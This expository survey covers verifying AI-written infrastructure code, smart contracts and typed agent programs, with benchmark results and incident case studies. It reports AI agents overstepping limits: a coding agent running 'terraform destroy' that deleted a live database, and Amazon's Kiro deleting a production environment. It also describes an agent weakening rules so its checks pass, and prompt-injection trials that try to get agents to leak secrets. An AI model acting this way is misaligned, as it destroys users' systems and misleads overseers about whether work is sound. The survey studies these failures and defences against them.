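*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) went beyond planning and deployed AI-written files in a real AWS account. Its benchmark, DPIaC-Eval, has 153 tasks for CloudFormation, AWS's counterpart to Terraform. Six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, produced a deployable file on the first attempt in 21% to 30% of cases. Of the files with correct syntax, 42.7% failed during deployment. When given error messages, Claude 3.5 reached 95.5% within 15 attempts, and 98% with hints from a cloud engineer.

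A file could deploy successfully without matching the request. For 51 of the tasks, an expert listed the resources and settings that the request required. On average, 59% of the final files had all the resources, 41% had all the settings and only 25% had both. The feedback helps explain this, since AWS returns an error when it cannot create what a file specifies, but not when the file specifies the wrong kind of database. Only 8.4% of the deployable files passed every applicable Checkov security rule, although the files passed about three quarters of the individual checks.

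Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, ran a similar test at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories with eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. They used all 458 IaC-Eval requests and allowed up to five attempts to produce a valid file. Some of the more recent models passed validation 80–90% of the time even on complex tasks, but the files typically broke five to fifteen Checkov rules each. Newer models did not break fewer rules. Files from GPT-5.1-codex-mini had 3,440 violations in total, compared with 3,056 for the older GPT-4o-mini, probably because newer models tend to include more resources, and each additional resource adds rules that a file can break. Checkov rated about 70% of the violations as low severity or informational, and none as critical.

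Hase and colleagues found much better results on intent than Zhang and colleagues did. Their judge, GPT-5.1, gave most files from the newer OpenAI models the top score. The models had improved in the meantime, but the two methods also measure different things, since an AI judge can give a high score to a file that lacks a setting an expert would require. Hase and colleagues warn that the judge may favour models from its own developer.

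*Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, May 2026) tested seven models on 17 of the IaC-Eval tasks. The models included GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which the paper labels "Claude Opus 4". These three passed `terraform validate` in 79% to 85% of cases. In the main comparison, none of their files passed every Checkov rule when the prompt did not mention security. When the prompt listed the scanners' rules and the settings they require, 23% of Claude's valid files passed Checkov and 93% passed Trivy, which the team had set to ignore minor findings. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 1% and 16%.

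The most common Checkov failures behind those numbers were storage buckets that did not send event notifications or copy their contents to a second region. A small clinic could reasonably want neither feature. A scanner's rules are a specification that someone else wrote for all users, and for many users it is over-strict, meaning that it rejects files they would be happy with. A low pass rate therefore makes the files look more dangerous than they are, and even a perfect score would not show that a file sets up what the user asked for.

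Frontier models have advanced since these tests. *InfraBench* (2026) evaluates agents as recent as Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but it tests how well they operate running infrastructure, so it is a poor guide to whether newer models write safer files. Success in its tasks also depends on what persists after the agent stops.

### Why a plan is not a proof about the cloud

A verifier needs a definition of what the artifact does. For Terraform, that would have to include the behaviour of every AWS service the file uses. AWS publishes no complete formal semantics for its services, so engineers work from documentation, the provider plug-in and experience. A proof about a Terraform file would therefore hold only for a model of AWS, and that model would always be incomplete. Hase and colleagues give the example of a file that requests a service in the Japan region, where it isn't available. A validator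 may accept the file because the restriction isn't part of the language. Zhang and colleagues mention files that pass static checks but fail when AWS tries to start the server, because they refer to an outdated machine image.

The meaning of a file can also change while its text stays the same. Vargas and colleagues did not fix the version of the AWS provider. Of the runs with surviving records, 82% used version 6.44.0 and 14% used 5.100.0. Several models wrote storage settings in a form that the provider had dropped in version 4, so files that were once valid now failed. A team can avoid this by pinning the provider version, but AWS itself can still change. In April 2023, AWS began blocking public access to new storage buckets by default, so a file that left the setting out would have created a less protected bucket in March than in May.

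A plan is also incomplete. AWS assigns some values, such as identifiers and network addresses, only when it creates a resource, so the plan marks them as unknown and a Rego rule cannot inspect them. The plan also leaves out most of what Terraform does not manage, so if an engineer used the AWS website to open a second route to the clinic's database, the plan might not show it. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) cites a survey in which only 6% of practitioners reported that code covered all their infrastructure.

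Trial deployment, as in DPIaC-Eval, uses the real service, so it doesn't need the missing semantics. But it tests only one deployment, and Zhang and colleagues ran theirs in an empty account so that earlier tests could not interfere. The clinic's encryption line would work there because there would be no database to replace. Hase and colleagues add that a trial deployment can create security risks, because it can put a real, insecure server in a public cloud.

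### An agent that deleted a live system

In February 2026, an AI agent destroyed engineer Alexey Grigorev's online course platform. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website using the Terraform files that already managed the course platform. The agent had advised keeping the two projects separate, but Grigorev combined them to save a few dollars a month.

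Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform therefore treated the account as empty and began creating duplicates of everything. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, Grigorev copied over an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, replacing the current state file with an older one that listed the live course platform. The agent then ran `terraform destroy` to finish more cleanly. The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored the data a day later.

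Fortune (2026) traces the loss to the setup mistake on the new laptop. Grigorev blames himself more for letting the agent run Terraform commands without reviewing the plans. Neither `terraform validate` nor a scanner would have helped, because the configuration was not at fault. Terraform can also produce a plan for a `destroy` command. With the older state file in place, that plan would have listed the live database for deletion, and the clinic's Rego rule would have rejected it.

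That rule works only if the agent can't bypass it, and this agent had been deleting resources directly through AWS's command-line tool, which doesn't use a Terraform plan. Deletion protection is an AWS setting that blocks the deletion of a database, whichever tool sends the request, until someone switches the setting off. Grigorev has since turned it on, moved the state file to shared storage, set up separate backups and stopped agents from running any Terraform commands.

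A stronger safeguard would be to give the agent an account whose access policy forbids deleting databases. Access policies are written in a language that a solver can handle, so Zelkova could check that this one permits no request to delete a database, whatever the Terraform files contain. The result would hold as long as the agent could not change its own permissions or switch to another account.

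Permissions were also central to a disputed incident at Amazon in December 2025. According to a Financial Times report based on four unnamed sources and relayed by The Decoder, engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon says the disruption affected a single service, which customers use to examine their cloud costs. It blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could cause trouble with any developer tool. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

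## Smart contracts: proofs about code that holds money

Smart contracts run on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A contract's code alone determines who can withdraw the money it holds, and developers normally can't edit that code after deploying it. Some projects let users vote to replace parts of the system, but a vote can take days, which is too slow to stop a theft that takes seconds.

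Contracts suit formal verification in ways that cloud configurations don't. Every computer on the network must get the same result from the same transaction, so the machine that runs contracts follows exactly defined rules. Important contracts can also be very short. According to the security firm Zellic, WETH, which many other contracts use to handle Ethereum's currency, ether, has 51 lines of code and seven functions that do more than read data. The code is usually public, so anyone, including attackers, can check it.

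AI systems can now write contracts that compile and run, but these often do something other than what the requester wanted. In *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, Goel, Gliozzo and colleagues (2026) had a language model describe 500 existing contracts in about 140 words each, then generated new contracts from the descriptions. When they replayed the same transactions on both versions, the new contracts matched the originals on 53.9% of the transactions that involved a contract's own special rules. Some of the shortfall comes from the descriptions, which left out many rules, as a real client's request might.

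### From a rule to a failing transaction

People usually call a verifier for smart contracts a prover. Suppose a contract records how many tokens each account owns and has this function for sending them, in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts:

```
function transfer(address to, uint256 amount) external {
    uint256 fromBalance = balance[msg.sender];
    uint256 toBalance = balance[to];
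    require(fromBalance >= amount);
    balance[msg.sender] = fromBalance - amount;
    balance[to] = toBalance + amount;
}
```

Here `msg.sender` is the account making the call, and `require` cancels the transaction if its condition is false. A transfer should move tokens without creating or destroying any. Certora, a company that makes a widely applicable contract prover, has its own language for such requirements. As RareSkills' *Certora Require, Assert, and Satisfy* explains, a specification in it consists mainly of rules and a block that describes the contract's functions:

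```
methods {
    function balance(address) external returns (uint256) envfree;
}

rule transferKeepsSum(address to, uint256 amount) {
    env e;
    mathint sumBefore = balance(e.msg.sender) + balance(to);
    transfer(e, to, amount);
    mathint sumAfter = balance(e.msg.sender) + balance(to);
    assert sumAfter == sumBefore;
}
```

The rule resembles a test, except that it gives no values for the sender, the recipient, the amount or the starting balances. The prover treats them all as unknowns and turns each step of the function into a statement about them. With s for the sender, t for the recipient, a for the amount and B for the balances before the call, the solver receives:

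```
B(s) ≥ a
B1 is B, except that B1(s) = B(s) − a
B2 is B1, except that B2(t) = B(t) + a
B2(s) + B2(t) ≠ B(s) + B(t)
```

The first three lines describe the code, and the last says that the rule fails. If s and t are different accounts, the amount cancels out and the last line is false. But the solver can choose the same account for both:

```
s = t = account 1     B(s) = 100     a = 100     B2(s) = 200
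```

If an account holding 100 tokens sends them all to itself, it ends up with 200, because the function reads the recipient's balance before subtracting the amount and then overwrites the subtraction. Certora (2022) lists faulty self-transfers among the errors its prover has found in clients' contracts. Subtracting the amount before reading the recipient's balance fixes the error. The solver then finds that no values satisfy the formula, which proves the rule for every pair of accounts and every amount.

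Developers can also state an invariant, a condition that must always hold, such as "all balances add up to the total supply". A prover establishes it by induction, checking that the condition holds when the contract is created and that, if it holds before a call to any function, it still holds afterwards. This covers transaction sequences of any length. However, the prover considers every starting state that satisfies the invariant, including states the contract could never reach, and may report a failure in one of them. A developer then has to find and prove another invariant that rules those states out.

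Some requirements remain hard to express. *Neuroforger* (2026) gives the example of requiring that users can always find a sequence of transactions that leaves no money stuck in the contract. Verification tools usually can't handle this requirement because the sequence can be any length, while their specification languages describe a fixed number of transactions.

Arithmetic causes more trouble in practice. Solvers handle addition and comparison well but can take impractically long when a formula multiplies or divides unknown numbers. Cedar avoids the problem by allowing multiplication only by a constant. An exchange has to multiply amounts by prices, so engineers often replace a difficult function with an abstraction that keeps only a few facts about it. The abstraction might keep only the fact that a larger payment never buys fewer tokens. If the facts it keeps are always true of the real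 function, a proof about the abstraction also holds for the real code, though the prover may report failures that could never occur. But if the abstraction assumes something false about the function, such as that division is exact, the prover can accept code that loses money.

### Balancer: two true theorems and a rounding error

Balancer is an exchange where users trade against shared pools of tokens. People who deposit tokens receive pool tokens, which represent a share of the pool. On 3 November 2025 an attacker took $128.64 million from Balancer pools on six blockchain networks in under 30 minutes, according to *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025). Estimates of the total vary. BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026) puts reported recoveries at about $45 million. The faulty code dates from 2021, before AI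 systems wrote much production code, but the case is instructive because Certora had used its prover on these pools before the attack.

Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025) explains what that review had established in 2022:

- The pool tokens that users hold never add up to more than the recorded total supply.
- Nobody can create new pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

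These properties are sensible, and they rule out creating pool tokens from nothing. But neither limits what a user pays to swap one token for another, and the attacker made the money through such swaps.

These pools hold tokens of similar value, such as ether and staked ether (ether that earns interest by helping to run the network). Before calculating a swap, the code multiplies each amount by an exchange rate to put everything in common units. The blockchain's machine handles only whole numbers, so the result has to be rounded, and Balancer's code always rounded it down. So when a user asked to receive an exact amount, the code underestimated the amount going out and charged too little.

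Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who work at the security firm OpenZeppelin, took the rate 1.058132 and the amount 17 from an attack transaction. Applying that rate to three amounts shows why developers had thought the error harmless:

| Units the user takes | Exact value after scaling | Value the code used | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.99 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 52.91 | 52 | 1.7% |
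| 17,000,000 | 17,988,250.95 | 17,988,250 | 0.000005% |

For these tokens, one unit is a billionth of a billionth of a token, so even the 17 million units in the bottom row are worth far less than a cent. The error only matters when a pool is almost empty. Balancer lets users combine many swaps and settle at the end, so the attacker could nearly empty a pool by swapping pool tokens they didn't yet own for its contents. They then took 17 of the last 18 units of one token, underpaid, restored the balances and did it again. Barda and colleagues count 65 swaps in a single transaction.

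Each underpayment reduced the pool's calculated value. The price of a pool token is roughly that value divided by the number of pool tokens. Suppose the value is 1,000 and there are 1,000 tokens. If repeated rounding reduces the value to 900, each token costs 0.9 instead of 1, and someone who owes 500 tokens can settle the debt for 450. The attacker repaid the borrowed pool tokens at the reduced price and kept the difference.

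Certora has since identified two properties that it says would have exposed the fault. With D for the pool's calculated value and S for the supply of pool tokens, and D′ and S′ for the same quantities afterwards, they are:

```
Round trip:   swapping x of token A for token B, and then swapping back,
              never returns more than x of token A

Share value:  D′ / S′  ≥  D / S   after any operation by a user
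```

The share-value property would fail on a single underpaid swap, because D falls while S stays the same. Both properties look obvious now, and neither requires any knowledge of the attack. But writing them down might not have been enough to catch the bug. Certora acknowledges that replacing the pool's mathematics with an abstraction made the proofs simpler but could also hide small rounding errors. With an abstraction that divided exactly, the prover would have reported that the faulty code satisfied the round-trip property.

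This is hard to avoid. The central contract in the later version of Balancer was still too complex for the prover to handle in full, so Certora proved the round-trip rule for a simplified pool and wrote extra tests where the calculations were too difficult. The proof still covers tiny balances that a human tester might not try, but Certora says it doesn't rule out every exploit.

People had noticed the danger years earlier. They wrote in a comment in the original code that the rounding should have little effect, and none unless someone overrode the scaling function. Brener and colleagues describe how developers overrode it in July 2021 to include exchange rates, and carried the change over to the pools that the attacker later emptied. The comment was effectively a specification, but no tool enforced it because it was in English. A formal rule that scaling must never discard a fraction would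 have failed verification as soon as the override appeared.

Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) adds that the security firm reported the same kind of rounding fault in a related type of pool in October 2021. It rated the severity "undetermined" because it couldn't tell whether the fault was exploitable. In 2022 it reviewed the pools that the attacker later emptied, but the mathematics library was outside the agreed scope. The firm had found similar faults in April 2021 with a fuzzer, a program that runs a contract on large numbers of random inputs. It recommends fuzzing the parts that a formal model simplifies, which seems right, since a fuzzer runs the real arithmetic and a prover may not.

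### Moonwell: a price without a currency

In Moonwell's case, an AI system had helped write the change. Moonwell is a lending service where borrowers put up one token as security for a loan of another. If the security becomes worth too little, anyone can repay part of the loan and take some of the security at the current price. The contract gets that price from a feed called an oracle.

One of the accepted tokens is cbETH, a form of staked ether worth about 1.12 ether. With ether at roughly $1,960 in February 2026, its price in dollars should have been:

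```
1.12 ether per cbETH  ×  1,960 dollars per ether  ≈  2,200 dollars per cbETH
```

A change that took effect on 15 February left out the multiplication, so the feed priced cbETH at $1.12. Automated traders immediately repaid small amounts of debt and collected 1,096 cbETH from borrowers. Other users borrowed cbETH against almost nothing. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that Moonwell's risk manager restricted new borrowing within four minutes, but correcting the feed required a five-day voting and waiting period. Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million in loans that nobody would repay.

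The change named Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author, but it isn't clear that Claude wrote the faulty part. Rekt's *Moonwell*, by an anonymous writer, blames the AI for the error but credits Claude specifically with other edits, including a check that the price is greater than zero. GitHub's AI reviewer left four comments on the change, human reviewers approved it, and 99.1% of the votes cast by Moonwell's token holders supported it. None of them noticed the missing multiplication. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the auditor who first drew attention to Claude's involvement later softened the criticism, saying that even a senior developer could have made the same mistake. The auditor still faulted Moonwell for not testing the change rigorously enough.

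A proof about the lending contract probably wouldn't have helped. Prices come from outside, so a prover normally lets the feed return any positive number and checks that the contract behaves properly whatever the number is. The contract did behave properly for a token worth $1.12. Catching the error required a specification for the feed itself, and there are several candidates:

| Specification for the feed | Does $1.12 pass? | Limitation |
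|---|---|---|
| The price is greater than zero | Yes | Nearly every wrong price passes too |
| The price stays close to what the old feed gives | No | It relies on the old feed being right |
| One cbETH costs at least as much as one ether | No | It would reject a true price if cbETH lost enough value |
| The result is in dollars per cbETH | No | Somebody has to label each input with the right unit |

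Comparing the old and new feeds would have been the easiest check. The change was supposed to add a wrapper around existing feeds, so prices should have stayed about the same, and a trial run on a copy of the live blockchain would have shown cbETH losing 99.9% of its value. As with a rewritten Cedar policy, the old version could have served as the specification. Similarly, the trader Mikko Ohtamaa, whom Protos quotes, says that Moonwell had automated tests but none of them checked whether a price was reasonable.

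Checking units is more general, because the person who writes the specification doesn't need to know what cbETH is worth. The faulty feed returned ether per cbETH where the contract expected dollars per cbETH, and a program can detect that mismatch without considering any numbers. Trail of Bits has released a tool in which a language model labels the values in a contract with units and a mechanical check then looks for conflicts. In a comparison on faults from real audits, the tool found 93%, while ordinary prompts found 50%. The check is only as reliable as the labels, though, and the model could mislabel the cbETH rate as a dollar price.

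### KelpDAO: a contract that did what it should

On 18 April 2026 an attacker took about $292 million from KelpDAO without exploiting any fault in its contracts. KelpDAO issues rsETH, another token based on staked ether, and ran a bridge for moving it between blockchains. The bridge releases rsETH on one chain after receiving a message that somebody has locked up the same amount on another. Because a contract can't read data on other blockchains, it relies on outside services to confirm each message. LayerZero, the company that supplied this messaging system, lets each customer choose how many services must agree. KelpDAO's bridge required only one, which LayerZero itself ran.

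That service read the other blockchain through several computers. LayerZero says in its *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) that attackers, probably from North Korea, took over two of these computers and flooded others with traffic until the service relied on the compromised pair. The service then confirmed a deposit that had never happened, and the contract released 116,500 rsETH.

Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) argues that a formal model of the whole bridge would have exposed the weakness. Such a model would include the possibility that the confirming service might confirm a false message, and checking that case would show that a single false message could empty the bridge. Runtime Verification sells this kind of modelling, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But OpenZeppelin, a competitor that sells other security services, agrees that the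 contracts worked exactly as written and that an ordinary code audit doesn't cover settings like the bridge's.

A rule that no single outside party can cause the bridge to release funds would have caught the problem, and a script could check it by reading two numbers from the configuration. But to write the rule, somebody would first have had to regard a common setting as a fault. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports that KelpDAO cited an analysis in which 47% of roughly 2,665 applications on LayerZero used the same arrangement. LayerZero initially blamed KelpDAO for ignoring its advice. In May it conceded that it should not have let its own service act alone for such valuable transfers. Whale Alert's *LayerZero report* (2026) summarises a later account in which LayerZero says that KelpDAO had previously required two confirmations and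 reduced the number to one.

### When AI writes the rules as well

Few developers know how to write rules for a prover, which Solana Compass' *Certora* describes as historically the main barrier to using one. AI systems might remove this barrier, and Certora released a tool called AutoProver for that purpose in July 2026. It had already launched AI Composer. Leybovich's *Certora Launches the First Safe AI Coding Platform for Smart Contracts* describes AI Composer as running the prover while an AI system writes the contract, so that the system can use the results as it works.

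*AutoACSL* (2026) describes an earlier research system, PropertyGPT, that wrote rules by showing GPT-4 relevant examples from Certora's published reports. Imitating experts has limits, since Certora's experts had left out the two properties that Balancer needed.

*Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) measures the quality of AI-written properties by planting faults in contracts and counting how many the properties detect. Human-written properties from Solady, an open-source library, detected 31.7%. GPT-4o's detected 16.6% with no examples in the prompt and 18.8% with two. For GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, adding two examples lowered the rate from about 15.5% to under 9%, possibly because most of the examples came from unrelated kinds of contract. All three models are now old, and the properties served as tests rather than as rules for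 a prover. The low human score is perhaps the more useful result, because a model that matched human authors would still miss most of the planted faults.

More recently, Goel and colleagues had a language model read a contract's description and write an executable specification, a short Python program that predicts how the contract should respond to each transaction. They then planted mistakes in real contracts and looked for transactions where the Python program and the faulty contract disagreed.

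The programs caught 94.3% of conventional mistakes, such as a missing permission check. But programs based only on the names of the contract's functions caught 87.5%, so most of the success came from knowing how contracts usually behave. The programs caught 65.9% of mistakes in rules specific to one contract when the model had a short description, and 87.5% when it had the complete requirements. They did much worse on errors that AI models make when writing whole contracts than on planted errors. In the test with conventional mistakes, they also disagreed with correct contracts on 14.4% of steps, and somebody has to investigate each disagreement.

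Other automatic checks did even worse. Slither, which searches contracts for known kinds of vulnerability, gave a new warning after only 3 of 200 edits that removed a permission check or similar safeguard. An AI judge caught 65% of planted mistakes but flagged about 80% of the contracts that had none.

Goel and colleagues also found that acting on an automatic check can damage a contract. When an AI system rewrote contracts in response to another model's security findings, agreement with the originals fell from 95.3% to 82.5%. In a sample of the changes, 80% broke a stated requirement, while 14% blocked a real vulnerability that the requirements hadn't mentioned. A similar problem can arise when an agent writes both the rules and the contract. If the prover rejects a rule, the agent can correct the contract or weaken the rule, and the final report shows no failures either way. Jana and colleagues'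 pipeline for Terraform deliberately revised each policy until the existing configuration passed. If a contract had a real fault, this approach would make the fault part of the specification.

*Neuroforger* uses AI in a way that avoids this risk. People supply the properties, and GPT-5 searches for a counterexample, which it writes as a program that carries out the offending transactions. A separate check then tests whether the program violates the property. If the check fails, GPT-5 can try again, for a total of up to three rounds. The test set covers 27 properties of 17 versions of a simple bank contract. Nobody has to trust GPT-5 when the check confirms a counterexample, because running the program shows the violation. If GPT-5 finds no counterexample, the contract may still be faulty, and ruling that out requires a prover.

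## Type systems: guarantees that come with the language

Programmers who use a typed language already rely on a verifier. Every value in the language has a type, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a patient record. On every build, a type checker, usually part of the compiler, confirms that each operation will receive values of the types it expects, whatever inputs the program gets when it runs. The language supplies most of the specification, whereas a smart-contract prover can check only the rules that someone has written for that contract.

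How much a type checker establishes depends on what the types can record. Suppose an AI system will write a function that refunds a patient's payment in the clinic's billing software, along with the code that calls it.

### One function and four kinds of type

In Rust, the function could begin like this:

```
fn refund(payment: Payment, to: &Account, amount: Cents) -> Receipt
```

Suppose a clinic's payment function takes a payment, the account to pay and an amount in cents, and returns a receipt. With basic types alone, the compiler rejects a call that omits the account or swaps the account and the amount. If the clinic defines `Cents` and `Dollars` as separate types, the compiler also rejects an amount in the wrong unit. A similar unit check could have caught Moonwell's price error. Types can also list the allowed values. *Position* (2025), a paper on making AI-written code more reliable,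 suggests replacing free text such as "paid" or "shipped" with a fixed set of order statuses. With a short extra check wherever the code handles a status, the TypeScript compiler then reports any status the code has missed.

Rust adds rules about ownership. Every value has one owner, and other code can borrow it through either any number of read-only references or a single reference that can change it. No reference may outlive the value. These rules stop a program from reading memory it has already released, and they stop one thread from changing data while another is using it. They can also enforce a business rule. The `&` before `Account` means that the function only borrows the account, but it takes ownership of the payment, so the caller can't use the payment again:

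```
refund(payment, &account, amount);
refund(payment, &account, amount);   // error: use of moved value: `payment`
```

This prevents an accidental double refund as long as the program can't copy a `Payment` or load the same one from the database again.

The types so far put no limit on what else the function does. It could email the payment details to a stranger and still return a receipt. Some languages therefore record which outside resources a function may use. Scala 3 does this with an experimental feature called capture checking. A capability is a value that grants access to something, such as a file or a network connection, and the type of a function lists the capabilities it may hold:

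```
val calculate: Payment -> Cents            // holds no capabilities
val refund:    Payment ->{bank} Receipt    // may hold only the bank connection
```

The compiler rejects a version of `calculate` that writes to a file or contacts the bank.

Refinement types go further by attaching a condition to a value. In a typical notation, the amount could have this type:

```
amount: { a: Cents | 0 < a ≤ payment.paid }
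```

At each call, the checker has to prove the condition from what the surrounding code has established. Suppose the AI-written caller tests only that the amount is no larger than the payment. The checker asks an SMT solver whether any values satisfy:

```
a ≤ paid  ∧  ¬ (0 < a ≤ paid)
```

The solver can return a = −500 and paid = 2,000. A refund of −500 cents would charge the patient, so the program won't compile until the caller also tests that the amount is positive.

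| Kind of type | What it rules out here | What the author must write |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Missing or swapped inputs, dollars instead of cents | A type for each input, result and unit |
| Ownership | Use of released memory, reuse of a refunded payment | Whether a function borrows or takes each input |
| Capability | Contact with anything except the bank | The resources, and which functions may use them |
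| Refinement | Negative refunds, refunds larger than the payment | The condition itself |

Further down the table, more of the specification comes from the project. The rule against using released memory is the same for every Rust program, so it can't differ from what this clinic wanted. But somebody at the clinic has to write the refund limit and can get it wrong, as can programmers who write fuller contracts in verification languages such as Dafny and Verus.

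All four checks would accept a call that sends the patient's refund to Dr Osei, whose account has the same type as the patient's. A refinement type could require the refund to go to the account that made the payment, but somebody would have to think of that rule, and it would also reject a refund to a patient who had changed banks.

### Letting a model write only well-typed code

A language model writes code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Constrained decoding checks each candidate token before adding it and discards those that would break a rule. Many earlier systems enforced only grammar, but Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* that type errors caused 94% of the compilation failures in AI-written TypeScript. Their system therefore checks whether the unfinished program can still be completed as a well-typed one.

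In one example, a model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` needs text. The model's most likely continuation, `, 10)`, is grammatical but would pass a number where text is required. The system searches for operations that convert a number to text, finds `.toString()`, and allows that continuation instead. Across models with 2 to 34 billion parameters, this method more than halved compilation errors when the models wrote new code or translated it from another language. The share of programs that worked correctly rose much less, by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms.

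Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) did not find even that modest benefit when they retested the method on the same six models, with ten runs per setting, in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*. Unconstrained models produced more working programs in nearly every comparison. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% of one set of exercises without constraints and 72.3% with them.

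The constraints covered only part of TypeScript, excluding imports, user-defined types and calls to functions defined later in the file, so they acted as an over-strict specification. Of 4,231 compiling programs that the smallest model wrote without constraints, the constraint checker would have rejected 982. In one exercise, a model tried to call `isPalindrome` before defining it. The system blocked the name after `is`, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for invalid numbers, and produced a program that was well typed but wrong. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

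Biagiola and colleagues got better results in TOML, a simple configuration format whose rules the checker could cover completely. Constraints improved correctness there by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Constraints help stronger models less because those models make fewer of the errors that constraints prevent. Without constraints, 98.1% of Qwen's TypeScript programs compiled, but about one in six programs compiled and failed the exercise's tests. All these models are now old, and newer ones presumably make even fewer type errors.

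*Generative Compilation* (2026) fills in the missing parts of a partial Rust program so that the ordinary compiler can check it, including whether it follows the ownership rules, while the model is still writing. This avoids rebuilding the type checker to handle unfinished code. The model also receives the compiler's error message, whereas constrained decoding removes invalid tokens without explanation.

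### A typed plan for infrastructure

Terraform's language has only limited types, so *Multi-Agent Code-Orchestrated Generation for Reliable Infrastructure-as-Code* (Khan, Wasif and colleagues, 2025) adds a typed stage before it. In the paper's system, MACOG, a language model turns a request into a graph of resources and their connections. The graph is well typed if every resource has the fields that the cloud provider's schema requires and there are no circular dependencies. Another component converts the graph into Terraform, using constrained decoding to allow only valid grammar and field names. MACOG then converts the file back into a graph and confirms that it matches the original before running checks such as `terraform validate`, Rego policies and a trial deployment.

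Khan and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 74.0% of IaC-Eval's tasks with MACOG and 54.9% with only hints from similar solved tasks. MACOG's score fell to 64.9% without constrained decoding and to 56.9% without the trial deployment. These figures are uncertain because a caption in the paper labels MACOG's scores "placeholder values", although the text presents them as results.

MACOG's types also cover less than its component names suggest. A requirement such as encryption is only a label in the graph, and later tools have to check that it is met. The "Security Prover" runs Rego rules and scanners. The clinic's encryption change would also be well typed, because the graph doesn't show what Terraform would delete.

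### Limiting what an agent's code can read and send

Many AI agents act by writing short programs that call tools. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, require an agent to write these programs in Scala 3, and their system, TACIT, type-checks each one before running it. Confidential files arrive in a wrapper called `Classified`. The agent can apply a function to the contents only if the function holds no capabilities, and the result stays wrapped:

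```
secret.map(s => s.length)         // accepted
secret.map(s => file.write(s))    // rejected: the function uses a file
```

To summarize a confidential contract, the agent can pass the wrapped text to a separate, trusted model, which returns a wrapped summary. The user sees the summary on screen, but the agent sees only `Classified(****)`.

A rule that judges each action separately could miss the leak this prevents. An agent may have permission to read a contract and to contact a cloud service, and the harm comes from sending the contract to the service. A sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can reach, has the same weakness.

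Odersky and colleagues tested two models on a software project with a folder of secrets. Each model faced 120 trials in which an ordinary task came with hidden malicious instructions, and 11 in which the user asked for the secrets directly or under a pretext. Without the wrapper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 revealed secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 did so in 11. With the wrapper, neither model revealed any, and both completed at least as many of the ordinary tasks.

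Writing typed programs reduced agents' success rates little or not at all in most tests. Three models solved 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points more customer-service tasks than with ordinary tool calls, while MiniMax's success rate at repairing software fell from 43.3% to 41.7%. The loss looks larger in a comparison with CaMeL, a defence that tracks sensitive data while the agent's program runs. With OpenAI's o4-mini, TACIT completed 53% of the office tasks, against CaMeL's published 81%, although Odersky and colleagues describe the two systems' success rates as comparable.

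The guarantee covers access and leaks through the program's ordinary outputs. An agent could still summarise the wrong contract, or reveal a little about a secret through the time a calculation takes. If the agent has permission to start an external program, Scala's types don't constrain what that program does.

Type-checking a whole action before it runs also prevents half-finished changes. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, give the example of an agent that has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new balance as a number. Its code subtracts the 50 but returns a sentence instead of a number. An untyped system could change the balance before discovering the error, but LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance remains 100. Code that subtracted 500 and returned a number would still pass the type check. In a test on web research, the compiler rejected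 8.6% of the programs that the agent wrote, and the agent could use the error messages to try again.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies capabilities without a typed language. The program that runs a coding agent holds a list of capabilities, each of which pairs a kind of action, such as reading files, with a limit, such as one folder. The program refuses any tool call that no capability covers. This approach is easier to add to an existing agent, but it checks each call as it happens and doesn't follow what the agent does with the data afterwards.

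### Escape hatches

Most typed languages let programmers bypass some checks. A cast makes the compiler treat a value as having a particular type without proof, and TypeScript also has comments that suppress type errors. Rust has `unsafe` blocks, in which code can access memory directly or call functions written in other languages. *KaPilot* (2026) explains that responsibility for safety inside such a block passes from the compiler to the programmer, and that the keyword makes the code easy to find.

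A reviewer worried about memory errors can therefore start with the unsafe blocks. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that these blocks contain about 4% of Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or some 200,000 lines. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust, which was in unsafe code, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million for Android's C and C++. The extra time people have had to find flaws in the older code is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes.

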